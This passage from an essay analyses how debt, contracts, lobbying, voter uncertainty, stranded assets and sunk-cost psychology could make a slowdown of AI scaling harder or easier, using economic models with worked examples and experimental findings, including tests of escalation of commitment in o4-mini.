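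Brander and Lewis also assume the companies already have their equipment, so their result applies more directly to how hard a developer sells its services than to how many data centres it builds, though they say a similar model could cover competition in research.

Other economists changed the assumptions and got different answers. Povel and Raith (2004) list models in which debt makes companies more aggressive, less aggressive, or either. In *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts*, lenders know less than the borrower and design the loan accordingly. The costs of that loan outweigh the incentive to expand, so indebted companies compete less aggressively. *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly* (Brander and Lewis 1988) adds bankruptcy costs. When these costs are proportional rather than fixed, the relationship between debt and output is U-shaped, so moderate debt reduces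 output and heavy debt raises it. We therefore have good theoretical reason to expect that debt will change how AI developers compete, but we can't predict the direction from theory alone.

Competition may also lead companies to borrow in the first place. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares training AI to educating workers. In its model, companies invest as much as they can to stay ahead, and most of these investments don't pay off. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, whether a developer invests too much depends on where its new customers come from. It invests too much if it mostly takes them from rivals, but too little if most of them had been using free models, because some of the benefit then goes to those customers. Under standard assumptions about pricing, the direct effect is too little investment.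 The paper judges investment by profits, customers' benefits and the cost of computing, and leaves out any risk of catastrophe.

### Waiting before building, running afterwards

A company that has not yet built anything often has a good reason to wait. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that companies can rarely undo an investment but can usually delay it, so waiting for information has a value, which economists call *option value*.

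Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal chance. Building it now brings an average profit of 10. If the company will learn the answer within a year, it can wait and build only in the good case, which brings a profit of 50 half the time, or 25 on average. It should wait, even though building now is profitable on average. If the two possible values were 190 and 30, building now would still bring 10 on average, but waiting would bring 45. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, states the general rule that a company should usually require more than a positive expected profit before making an irreversible investment under uncertainty.

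Once the data centre exists, uncertainty is a reason to keep it open. Suppose it will lose 5 this year and has an even chance of being worth 30 or nothing next year. If the company closes it, the staff and customers leave and it cannot reopen. Staying open costs 5 and preserves a chance worth 15 on average, so the company should accept the loss. In conditions like these, the company might neither build another data centre nor close the one it has.

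Companies' response to a possible limit on AI training therefore depends heavily on when the government signals it. Some companies that have not yet built their data centres will wait to see what the government does, but those that have already built them have reason to keep running them and hope that the limit never comes. Pindyck stresses stability and credibility for governments that want to encourage investment. By the same logic, a government that wanted less investment in scaling could reduce it just by leaving companies uncertain about its plans.

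A developer may also say that it will build now and pause later if its models become dangerous. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cautions that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the company has a credible right to choose later, a limited loss and a real decision to make then. A developer that would go bankrupt during a pause doesn't meet these conditions.

Competition reduces the value of waiting, even for a company with no debts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. The winner takes the whole prize, but a catastrophe would hurt both equally. If the rival is certain to deploy when a company waits, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the company's choice, because it faces the same risk either way. Suppose the prize is 20 and deployment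 carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 500. Deploying first is worth 20 − 50 = −30 and waiting is worth −50, so deploying is better by 20. If each would lose 5,000 instead, deploying is worth −480 and waiting −500, so the difference is still 20.

It drops out only because the rival will go ahead regardless. If waiting gave even a 50% chance that the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth −25 in the first case and −250 in the second, making it the better choice in both. For a race already under way, Tan defends the assumption that the rival won't wait. Cancelling every developer's debts would not stop this race. Tan proposes two ways to change the outcome: making developers privately liable for unsafe deployment, or making the winner share the prize.

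### Contract terms that would change the result

In the risk-shifting example, the owner with debts of 80 would pause if the company also held enough of its shareholders' money in cash. With 40 in cash, pausing and continuing are each worth 55 to the owner. With 50, pausing is worth 65 and continuing 60. The choice in this example depends on the debt minus the cash, so a developer that raised a lot by selling shares could owe a great deal and still be free to pause.

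When a debt falls due also matters. According to Myers, debt that matures before an investment decision does not distort that decision, because by then the owners have either repaid the lenders or handed over the company. Short loans also give owners and lenders regular chances to renegotiate. But they make a developer dependent on its lenders, who can refuse to renew its loans if they think a pause will ruin the company, or refuse to fund more scaling if they think it has become too risky.

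A *take-or-pay* contract, which requires a developer to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, acts much like a debt to the supplier. Gradient Flow's *The AI Boom's Hidden Payment Schedule* reports that payments generally start only when the supplier delivers the capacity, and that a very large data centre can take 24 to 36 months to build. A developer that pauses soon after signing may therefore have a couple of years to find another use for the capacity. The right to cancel matters even more. Chicago Booth notes that a ten-year contract offers lenders little protection if the customer can leave after 90 days. Such a contract also does little to stop the customer from pausing, since the customer can cancel it.

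When a developer leases chips, someone else owns them and may be left with them if the developer stops paying. A third party may also guarantee the debt, as the chipmaker Broadcom did in a 2026 deal for computing that Anthropic leases. Guarantees make borrowing cheaper, but lenders who expect the guarantor to pay have less reason to care whether the developer takes risks.

Lenders often add *covenants*, clauses that restrict the borrower. Myers compares a company that accepts them to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The effect of covenants on a slowdown depends on their terms. A limit on new borrowing could slow scaling, but a company that paused could breach a clause requiring rising revenue. A ban on dividends helps with debt overhang, because owners who cannot take money out may as well invest it. Myers warns, though, that they may then choose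 projects that are too risky or not worth doing.

The order in which a company repays its lenders can have a similar effect. Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) found that the best arrangement gives early lenders some priority but saves some for later ones. In the overhang example, a new lender who was repaid first could safely lend the 10 for the project that returns 25. The company would repay that loan from its 75 and have 65 left for the old lenders, who would otherwise get 50. Arrangements like this let a struggling developer keep investing, so they could prolong scaling as easily as save a safety project.

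A right to defer payment would help a developer that wants to pause but cannot pay its bills meanwhile. In the risk-shifting example, an owner with a debt of 35 prefers to pause, because pausing is worth 60 to the owner and continuing is worth 57.5. But if the debt falls due before the paused company earns anything, the owner could lose everything by pausing, and so continues unless payment can be deferred. Deferral would not be enough with a debt of 80, because the owner would prefer to continue even with unlimited time to pay.

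That owner would need a discount on the debt to choose a pause. If the lenders agreed to accept 58 instead of 80 after a pause, the owner would get 37 from pausing and 35 from continuing, while the lenders would get 58 for certain instead of 55 on average. Any figure between 55 and 60 leaves both sides better off, so one might expect them to make such a deal whenever a pause was worthwhile.

A developer and its lenders may fail to agree on a discount for pausing because the lenders cannot tell what the owner would do without it. A company that already planned to pause would ask for the discount too. Myers makes a similar point about debt overhang. Lenders need to know what a project is worth, but the managers who could tell them have a reason to mislead them. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) finds that in Brander and Lewis's model, renegotiation may undo the commitment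 that debt creates when both sides have the same information, but generally does not when one side knows more. A developer and its lenders could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing on the discount when they sign the loan and letting an outside evaluator decide whether a safety problem justifies a pause.

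## Models of how governments and households come to oppose a slowdown

A developer can pause its own work by reaching an agreement with its lenders, but slowing the whole industry usually takes a government, which also has to deal with shareholders, workers and taxpayers who were counting on growth from AI.

### Small groups with a lot to lose

Suppose a limit on AI training would cost ten companies $5 billion each and give 300 million people extra safety that each of them values at $300. The public would gain $90 billion and the companies would lose $50 billion, so the limit would be worth having. But a company with $5 billion at stake will hire lobbyists, whereas few people would campaign for $300, especially since they would get the benefit without campaigning. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson later used it to explain the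 politics of regulation. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes Wilson's view that issues such as clean air need campaigners who can organise the public.

The same reasoning applies to household savings. A worker whose pension would lose $300 in a slowdown has no more reason to campaign than one who would gain $300 worth of safety. Small shareholders therefore matter mainly because they vote or because officials protect their savings without being asked. Colgan and colleagues call the second effect *structural power*, meaning that policymakers hesitate to damage important assets even if the owners do nothing to defend them.

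Olson's argument does not explain why money already spent would make a slowdown harder. Coate and Morris (1995) point out in *Policy Persistence* that an industry that can lobby well enough to keep a favourable policy could presumably have won it in the first place. In their model, an industry that has invested in response to a policy will pay more to keep it.

Suppose a company earns 10 from ordinary cloud computing. It can pay 3 to switch to training frontier models, which earns 14 if the government leaves training unrestricted and 6 if the government limits it. Switching back costs another 3. Unrestricted training harms the public by 9, and the official in charge will accept 2 of harm to society for every 1 in contributions.

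| | Company has not yet switched | Company has already switched |
|---|---|---|
| Value of unrestricted training to the company | 14 − 3 − 10 = 1 | 14 − (10 − 3) = 7 |
| Net cost to society, company included | 10 − (14 − 3 − 9) = 8 | (10 − 3) − (14 − 9) = 2 |
| Contribution the official requires | 4 | 1 |
| Outcome | Limit | No limit |

The company's willingness to pay rises by twice the cost of switching, because it no longer has to pay 3 to get in and would have to pay 3 to get out. If switching were free, having already switched would not change how much the company is willing to pay.

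This result also depends on the public being disorganised. An organised public would offer the official up to 9 to impose the limit, more than the 7 the company would offer to prevent it. Coate and Morris follow Olson in assuming that only the company can lobby. If they are right, heavy investment in AI is a much weaker obstacle to a limit where campaigners have already organised the people who want one.

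### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

Voters can reject a change that would leave most of them better off. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how with a trade example that works equally well for a slowdown. Out of 100 voters, 60 would gain 2 each and 40 would lose 2 each. If they all knew which group they were in, the slowdown would pass by 60 to 40. But suppose only 40 of the winners know they would win. The other 60 voters know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not who. Each of those 60 expects to lose 0.67, so the slowdown fails by 60 to 40, even though nobody is irrational or risk-averse.

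This kind of mistake tends to last because voters who wrongly reject a change don't find out whom it would have helped, so they will reject it again. If they wrongly accept a change, they see whom it hurts and can repeal it. Fernandez and Rodrik also found that people may vote against a change they expect to be temporary, even if they would support a permanent one, because adapting to it is not worthwhile. A short pause could meet the same opposition.

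The bias depends on who is uncertain. If none of the 100 voters knew how a slowdown would affect them, each would expect to gain 0.4 and all would vote for it. Ciccone (2001), in a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*, shows that when everyone is equally uncertain, uncertainty blocks only changes that make society poorer overall. If the people who know how a change would affect them are losers, uncertainty helps it pass. Suppose 20 of the 40 losers own AI companies and know that they would lose. The other 80 voters each expect to gain 1, so the slowdown passes 80 to 20.

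AI probably resembles this last case more than the trade example. Shareholders and staff can see what they would lose from a slowdown, but nobody can name the people it would save. Even if voters reject a slowdown, they will learn more about AI, because they will see who gets rich and who loses a job as scaling continues. Fernandez and Rodrik's model is therefore a weaker reason to expect lasting opposition to a slowdown than it first appears.

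### Taking the same risk as everyone else

Officials may also give in to investors because too many would otherwise fail at once. In Farhi and Tirole's *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), banks choose how much short-term debt to take on, knowing that they may be unable to renew it in a crisis. The government can save them by lowering interest rates. Part of the cost grows with the amount the banks need to borrow, but the rest is the same however many banks are in trouble, because cheap credit also funds bad projects elsewhere and encourages the next round of risky borrowing. A rescue is therefore worthwhile only if enough banks need one.

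Suppose ten companies each choose between a safe plan, which earns 4, and a gamble. The gamble earns 10 in good times and loses 6 in a slump, and the two are equally likely. If the government steps in during a slump, companies that gambled break even instead. Each failure costs the public 3, and a rescue costs 13 plus 1 for each company saved, so the government will step in only if at least seven companies would fail. A company that gambles alone earns 2 on average and would do better to play safe. If the other nine gamble, a company that joins them can count on a rescue in a slump, so it earns 5 on average, more than the 4 it would earn by playing safe.

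Farhi and Tirole call this *collective moral hazard*. Companies choose to take the same risks, whereas standard finance theory predicts that they will try to do well when others do badly. Breaking them into smaller companies doesn't help, because the problem is their combined risk. Promising never to rescue anyone doesn't help either, because the government will want to break that promise in a crisis. Farhi and Tirole propose limiting short-term debt in advance, starting with the institutions the government would be most tempted to save.

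An AI slowdown could itself cause a slump, and the easiest rescue might be to end the slowdown. Dropping a limit on training, like cutting interest rates, would help every exposed company at once. Developers, data centre owners and lenders who all depend on the same growth would therefore be protected against limits in a way that none of them would be alone. But the government could instead keep the limit and bail out the lenders, including banks and pension funds. This kind of bailout would make a slowdown easier, although Americans have mostly debated AI bailouts as a gift to the industry. The drawback is that lenders who expected a bailout would lend more in the meantime.

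### Building in the expectation that a limit will go

A *stranded asset* is one that loses its value early because policy or technology changes. The prospect of a limit on AI should discourage investors from building data centres that the limit would strand, but only if they expect it to last.

Suppose a government announces a limit on AI training that will start in two years. Ten investors each decide whether to spend 10 on a data centre for training, which will bring in 15 if the government drops the limit and 4 if the limit stays. The government values the limit at 28, but if it keeps the limit, it loses 5 in tax revenue, jobs and political support for each data centre built.

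| What investors expect | Data centres they build | Cost of keeping the limit | Government's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government will keep the limit | 0 | 0 | Keep it |
| The government will drop the limit | 10 | 50 | Drop it |

Both beliefs prove correct, and nobody loses money in either case. The fear of stranding data centres could therefore have affected policy even if none were ever stranded.

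In *All or nothing*, Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020) reached a similar result for a carbon tax. If investors foresee that the government will depart from the tax it announced, the only stable outcomes are no tax or a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels. Which one occurs depends on the lobbying power of the owners of land and fossil fuel reserves, not on that of energy companies or on the government's need for revenue. If this carried over to AI, lobbying by the owners of scarce sites and power supplies might matter more than lobbying by developers.

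*Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections* (Hagen and Kollenbach, 2025) confirms the all-or-nothing result for investors with perfect foresight. But when elections are uncertain, investors build some fossil fuel plants, and part of that capacity becomes worthless if the party with the higher tax unexpectedly wins. Even careful investors can therefore lose money, which gives them a reason to lobby after the election as well as before it.

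The self-fulfilling result holds only if the government thinks the benefits of a limit on training are smaller than the losses the limit would cause after heavy investment. If the government in the table valued the limit at more than 50, it would keep the limit even with all ten data centres standing, and investors who knew this would not build them.

A government can also abandon a rule because companies have done too little to prepare for it. In Biais and Landier's *Emission caps and investment in green technologies* (2025), green technology gets cheaper as more companies invest in it and learn from one another. If companies expect a cap on emissions, they invest, which makes the cap cheap enough to impose. If they expect no cap, they invest little, the technology stays expensive and the government drops the cap. The paper's example is the European Union's plan to ban new combustion cars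 from 2035. Few carmakers invested much in preparing for the ban, and the EU began to weaken it. Developers who expected no limit on AI might likewise neglect safety research, or tools for checking that rivals were complying, which would make a limit harder to introduce.

Biais and Landier's result reverses if each extra tonne of emissions does much more damage than the last. Low investment in green technology then makes the climate danger so great that the government imposes the cap. If each new generation of AI models adds more danger than the one before, a rush to build could similarly lead governments to impose the limit that investors hoped to avoid. Biais and Landier find the self-fulfilling case more plausible for the climate, but they rely on evidence about the falling cost of technologies such as solar power, which has little bearing on AI.

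### Debts that outlast a government

A government can deliberately limit its successor's choices. *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a conservative government that wants low public spending but knows its successor will want to spend more. By cutting taxes and borrowing, the conservatives leave the successor with debts to pay, so it spends less than it would like, though still more than the conservatives would. This makes taxes too low now and too high later, so the conservatives borrow extra only if they care enough about keeping spending low to accept that.

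A government that borrowed against the growth it expected from AI could unintentionally make a slowdown harder for its successor to accept. Suppose tax revenue will reach 110 if scaling continues and 103 under a slowdown, and public services cost 100. A successor with no debt can pay for services in either case. If it has to pay 8 a year on inherited debt, it will have 102 left for services if scaling continues, but only 95 under a slowdown. The slowdown reduces revenue by 7 with or without the debt, but with the debt, the government has to cut services or raise taxes. The debt could also slow AI development a little, since a government short of money has less to spend on subsidies for data centres.

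Pettersson Lidbom (2000), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested the theory on 277 Swedish municipalities between 1974 and 1994. Right-wing governments that were sure to lose office took on 15% more debt than if they had been sure to keep it, while left-wing governments in the same position took on 11% less. This fits Persson and Svensson's model, in which a left-wing government facing defeat saves money so that its successor will spend more, but not Alesina and Tabellini's, in which any government that expects to lose borrows more. Pettersson Lidbom had to estimate how likely each government thought defeat was, partly from how often power changed hands in each municipality. Municipalities where power changes hands often may also borrow differently for other reasons.

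Subsidies can have a similar effect. In Hagen and Kollenbach's model, a government that is likely to lose the next election can subsidise green energy so heavily that its successor no longer wants a high carbon tax. A government that favoured scaling could likewise subsidise data centres so that any later government would have more to lose from a slowdown.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

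The sociologist Harro van Lente described in 1993 how promises about a technology turn into requirements. Researchers promise a result, funders pay for it, and companies make plans that depend on it. After that, anyone who doesn't deliver has fallen behind. Moore's law, for example, began in 1965 as a prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers came to treat it as a timetable. In the same way, if a finance ministry includes growth from AI in its budget forecasts, a slowdown will look like a loss even if nobody is poorer than the year before.

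Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on van Lente's work to explain how AI companies keep attracting money. The paper uses *deep hype* to mean promises to transform civilisation at an indefinite date. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but a promise with no deadline is hard to disprove. A vague promise is also easier to attach to a new product after the old one fails. Such promises suit venture capital firms, which fund companies long before they make a profit. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that deep hype also makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future.

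The paper analyzes what leading figures in AI have said, so it is better evidence of their promises than of any effect on governments. It also presents the promises as inflated, a claim that is harder to defend given AI's progress since then. But van Lente's process does not require the promise to be false. A government may come to rely even more heavily on a promise that seems to be coming true.

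### Savers with more to lose from a catastrophe

Most people who own part of the AI industry also have much of their wealth in other assets. Suppose a slowdown would halve the value of AI companies, while a catastrophe would destroy everything. A founder with 90% of their wealth in AI would lose 45% of their total wealth in a slowdown, so on financial grounds alone they should accept one only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 45 percentage points. A saver with 10% in AI would lose 5%, so they should accept a slowdown if it reduced the chance by at least 5 points. The saver's threshold would be higher if a slowdown also hurt other companies, and both thresholds would be lower if the founder and saver also considered the risk to their lives.

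By this reasoning, the same shares create less opposition to a slowdown when they are spread across many households than when a few founders own them all. People may not vote according to such financial calculations, and experimenters have given people shares to test whether owning them changes votes.

Colgan and colleagues treat climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, and owners of assets exposed to it, such as coastal property. Wealth gives each group political power, so a policy that reduces the value of one group's assets also weakens that group's ability to resist the next policy. Many investors belong to both groups. In 2017, institutional investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 in support of the Paris climate agreement, arguing that limiting climate change would protect their investments.

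For AI, the exposed assets include almost everything a catastrophe could destroy, as well as the jobs and businesses that AI might replace. Their owners may organise too late. Colgan and colleagues recount that until the mid-1990s, the owners of property exposed to climate change were mostly unaware of the danger, and fossil fuel companies faced little opposition. The owners began to mobilise as the damage became visible. Job losses from AI might also lead people to mobilise, but a sudden catastrophe would come without warning.

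An investor who becomes worried about AI can sell their shares, but the buyer then has the same reason to oppose a slowdown. In Biais and Landier's model, a fund that controls enough companies can instead have them all invest in green technology, which leads the government to cap emissions. But Biais and Landier warn that, in practice, large passive funds have limited control over the companies they own.

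Owners' interests alone do not determine policy. Norway is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy. Colgan and colleagues attribute this to its culture, its position, and its strategy of turning oil wealth into a fund that can invest elsewhere.

### Paying the losers

If a slowdown benefits society overall, the winners can afford to compensate the losers. In the voting example, the 60 winners gain a total of 120 and the 40 losers lose a total of 80, so if the winners paid each loser slightly more than 2, everyone would be better off. Compensation can be effective without being just, as when Britain's Parliament abolished slavery and paid the slave owners, not the people they had enslaved.

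The losers may not believe they will be compensated. Fernandez and Rodrik observe that the winners, once they are a majority, can vote to stop paying. The government could pay in advance, but in their model nobody knows beforehand who the losers will be. AI companies and their lenders are easier to identify because they can point to particular contracts and loans. They may still refuse an offer because they expect a better one later, as Colgan and colleagues argue can happen in bargaining with polluters.

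Compensation can also encourage the investment that makes a limit expensive to keep. In the data centre example, suppose the government promises to cover each investor's loss of 6 if it keeps the limit. Building then earns 5 if the government lifts the limit and loses nothing if it doesn't, so all ten investors will build, and keeping the limit will cost the government 60. The government could avoid this by compensating only the owners of data centres that existed before it announced the limit, provided investors believed it would stick to that date.

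A government can also create new owners who would gain from the policy. In *Existential Politics*, Green proposes using international tax, finance and trade institutions to create such owners in green energy and constrain the owners of fossil fuels. For AI, the new owners might be companies that test models for safety or earn their money from running existing models. Coate and Morris's argument would then work in favour of a slowdown, because companies that had invested in these businesses would pay to keep the limit in place.

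## Experiments on sunk costs and on owning a stake

The companies, officials and voters in the models so far consider only future costs and gains. Real people may also continue a project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists have tested this for fifty years, mostly by describing a failing project and asking people whether they would put more money in. More recently, researchers have given people shares to see whether owning them changes how they vote.

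### Staw's failing division

*Escalation of commitment* means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. The psychologist Barry Staw designed the standard test of it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played a finance executive at a company with falling profits and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. They then read that five years later the division they chose had done either well or badly, and they divided another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, taking over from an executive who had already made the first.

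Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the same task to o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI. This table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first investment:

| First choice and its result | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, did badly | $13.1 million | $4.7 million |
| Own choice, did well | $9.2 million | $14.4 million |
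| Predecessor's choice, did badly | $9.4 million | $5.2 million |
| Predecessor's choice, did well | $8.4 million | $14.2 million |

The students gave the most money to a failing division that they had picked themselves, over $3.5 million more than they gave to a failing division they had inherited. The first $10 million had already been spent in both cases, so the gap measures the effect of having made the choice rather than the amount spent. Staw attributed the gap to self-justification, since cutting off the division would have meant admitting a mistake. The model gave more to whichever division was doing better, and it gave slightly less to failing divisions it had picked than to those it had inherited.

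### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre the full $15, $13 or $8. They excluded six people who were buying as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while both discount groups used 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

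This experiment is valuable because it involved real money and real behaviour over several months. But it included only 54 people, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that paying more makes people attend less. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if people respond to how much they have spent.

Arkes and Blumer found a much larger effect with an imaginary aircraft project. Students read that they ran an airline company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. A rival then began selling a similar plane that was faster and more economical. When asked, 85% of the students (41 of 48) said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Other students read that the company had not started the project, and that an employee wanted to spend its last $1 million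 of research funds on such a plane. Of these students, 17% (10 of 60) agreed to spend the money.

The two versions differ in more than past spending, because the first plane is also nearly finished. Conlon and Garland varied spending and completion separately in 1993 and found that people responded to how complete a project was and hardly at all to how much it had already cost. If that is right, much of what looks like a reaction to money already spent is a wish to finish the project.

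Past spending may also change what people believe. In another experiment, students who read that the plane was 90% complete put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 among those who read that nobody had started it. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether people continued because they were optimistic or became optimistic to justify continuing. If AI investors react the same way, the money they have already spent will raise their expectations of abundance, and it will be hard to tell whether they keep investing because of that spending or because they sincerely expect abundance.

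Sunk costs can also discourage new spending. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they owned a printing company and could buy a bankrupt rival's excellent press for $10,000. Among students told they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77% would buy it. Only 53% would if they had just spent the $200,000 on a press of their own, because buying another would make the first look like a waste. A developer that had just filled a data centre with chips might hesitate to replace them for the same reason, which would slow scaling a little.

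One of Arkes and Blumer's best-known questions may not measure the effect of sunk costs. Students imagined that they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and a more enjoyable one for $50. 54% chose the $100 trip, apparently to avoid wasting the larger sum. But when other students imagined winning a free trip and choosing between the same two, 51% still chose the $100 one, perhaps because they doubted that a cheaper trip could really be better. Students who had taken economics did no better on the ski question than those who hadn't. Arkes and Blumer concluded that general instruction in economics does not help, but that conclusion depends on whether the question measures the effect of sunk costs.

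### How well the results have held up

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), better known as the Many Labs project, repeated tests of 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten findings replicated consistently, including the basic sunk cost effect. For that test, participants imagined holding a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day. In the original study, people were marginally more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free.

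Staw's result has replicated less well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the task with 365 Polish speakers, about one and a half times Staw's sample. Participants gave more to whichever division was succeeding, regardless of who had made the first choice. Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing, which may have weakened the feeling of responsibility. But Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, had also found no escalation among people responsible for a failing choice. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result.

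*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, combined several decades of research on escalation. According to *The psychology of project termination*, a review published by the Project Management Institute, researchers have studied three causes of escalation far more than the rest: sunk costs, self-justification and closeness to completion. The meta-analysis supports all three, but its average effects are probably too high because journals have tended to publish experiments that showed an effect.

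The effect may also shrink or reverse when people make real decisions. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the opposite effect in a task that measured their behaviour. They also cite evidence of sunk cost effects outside the laboratory, in online auctions where every bidder pays and among doctors who continue a failing treatment they would not start with a new patient. People probably give some weight to sunk costs, but the gap between 85% and 17% on the aircraft question is a poor guide to how much weight a company board would give them.

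### What makes people more or less willing to stop

If Staw was right about responsibility, replacing the person in charge should reduce escalation, but the evidence is mixed. Arkes and Blumer repeated the aircraft question but described the company in the third person instead of asking participants to imagine being its president. The share willing to finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%, but only 5% would start one, so most of the effect remained. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility increases escalation but isn't necessary for it.

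A successor may feel bound by a predecessor's spending. Białek and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Olivola in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. In 2022, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested directly whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists their result as mixed.

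People whose decisions are public have a selfish reason to continue projects they have already invested in. In a series of experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated decision-makers who put more into a project after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. Without an earlier investment, observers preferred those who held back. The pattern persisted when real money was at stake. An executive who halts an expensive project can therefore expect to look worse for it. They may continue it to protect their reputation even though they know the money is gone, in which case teaching them about the sunk cost fallacy would not help.

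Groups may escalate more than individuals, at least when they consist of AI models. Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini discuss the investment before deciding. The pairs escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when the two were equals. The model had shown almost no such tendency alone.

In a separate test, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. The scenario combines too many pressures to tell which of them mattered. Still, a company that lets AI agents advise on its investments would be unwise to rely on tests of a single agent working alone.

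People can also decide in advance what would make them stop. In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared several remedies and found that people put less into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. For AI, a stopping rule could list the test results that would halt a training run, and it is best set before the run starts, when nobody has a decision to defend.

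Stopping rules have two weaknesses. First, Heath found in 1995 that people who set a budget may quit when they reach it even if continuing would be worthwhile, so a badly chosen rule can end a good project. Second, whoever sets a rule can usually relax it, and is most tempted to do so when it is about to apply. A developer that wanted to bind itself would let somebody else apply the rule.

### Giving voters a stake

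Shares differ from a sunk cost because they can still gain or lose value, so their owner has a good reason to care what happens next. An experiment in Israel, published by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo in 2019, suggests that people who own shares in AI won't necessarily vote against slowing it down.

J-PAL's *The Effects of Exposure to Financial Markets on Voter Behavior in Israel* describes an experiment in which Jha and Shayo recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis before the March 2015 election, with extra weight on swing voters. They randomly chose 1,036 participants to receive financial assets worth $50 or $100, and the others received nothing. Most recipients got Israeli or Palestinian shares, and the rest got vouchers to buy shares. Every week, recipients got an update on their holdings and decided whether to trade up to a tenth of them.

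About 25% of the people without assets voted for parties that favoured the peace process, and the share was 6 percentage points higher among those offered assets. Winter-Levy (2018), in *If you want Israelis to favor peace negotiations let them trade stocks*, reports from an earlier version of the study that support for Likud, the more hawkish governing party, was about 5 points lower among this group. The shift in voting preferences remained a year later.

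The recipients don't seem to have voted for their own profit. A third of them, again chosen at random, had to sell all their shares a week before the election, and they moved towards the peace parties at least as much as the others. Whether people held Israeli or Palestinian shares made no difference. An election that moved share prices by 5% would also have been worth at most $5 to anyone.

Jha and Shayo's explanation is that people who followed the market learned what the conflict was costing the economy. Recipients of assets read more financial news and learned more about finance. Israel's right-wing parties mostly present concessions as the great danger, while the left presents the existing policy as costly. The recipients became more aware of the existing policy's risks, and those who most disliked risk increased their support for concessions the most, because they had come to see concessions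 as safer.

If savers reacted to AI in the same way, owning shares could make them more worried about a catastrophe and more willing to accept a slowdown.

Winter-Levy points out that moves towards peace tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so the policy that was good for shareholders was also the safer one. But an AI slowdown might lower the price of AI shares, and someone who watched their shares fall each time a politician proposed a pause might conclude that pauses are dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that owning shares changes people's votes through what they learn, but what they would learn about AI could make them either more or less likely to support a pause.

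A similar experiment in Britain moved people to the right on economic questions, which covered personal responsibility, inequality and the role of luck in success. According to Naked Capitalism's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* (2021), exposure to assets shifted people's values by 9–12% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, and most of the change lasted a year. In Israel, attitudes to economic policy hadn't changed. Voters who become more sceptical of government might also become more sceptical of government limits on AI, but views on luck and inequality are very different from views on AI safety. A closer test would be to give randomly chosen people shares in AI companies and then ask them about a pause.

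### From students to boards and ministers

Jha and Shayo chose the recipients at random, so optimists' greater willingness to invest cannot explain their result. But an experiment with $100 in shares is very weak evidence of how a founder or early employee with most of their wealth in one company would behave. The Israeli result shows that people can change their votes for reasons other than profit, but profit may still matter when billions are at stake.

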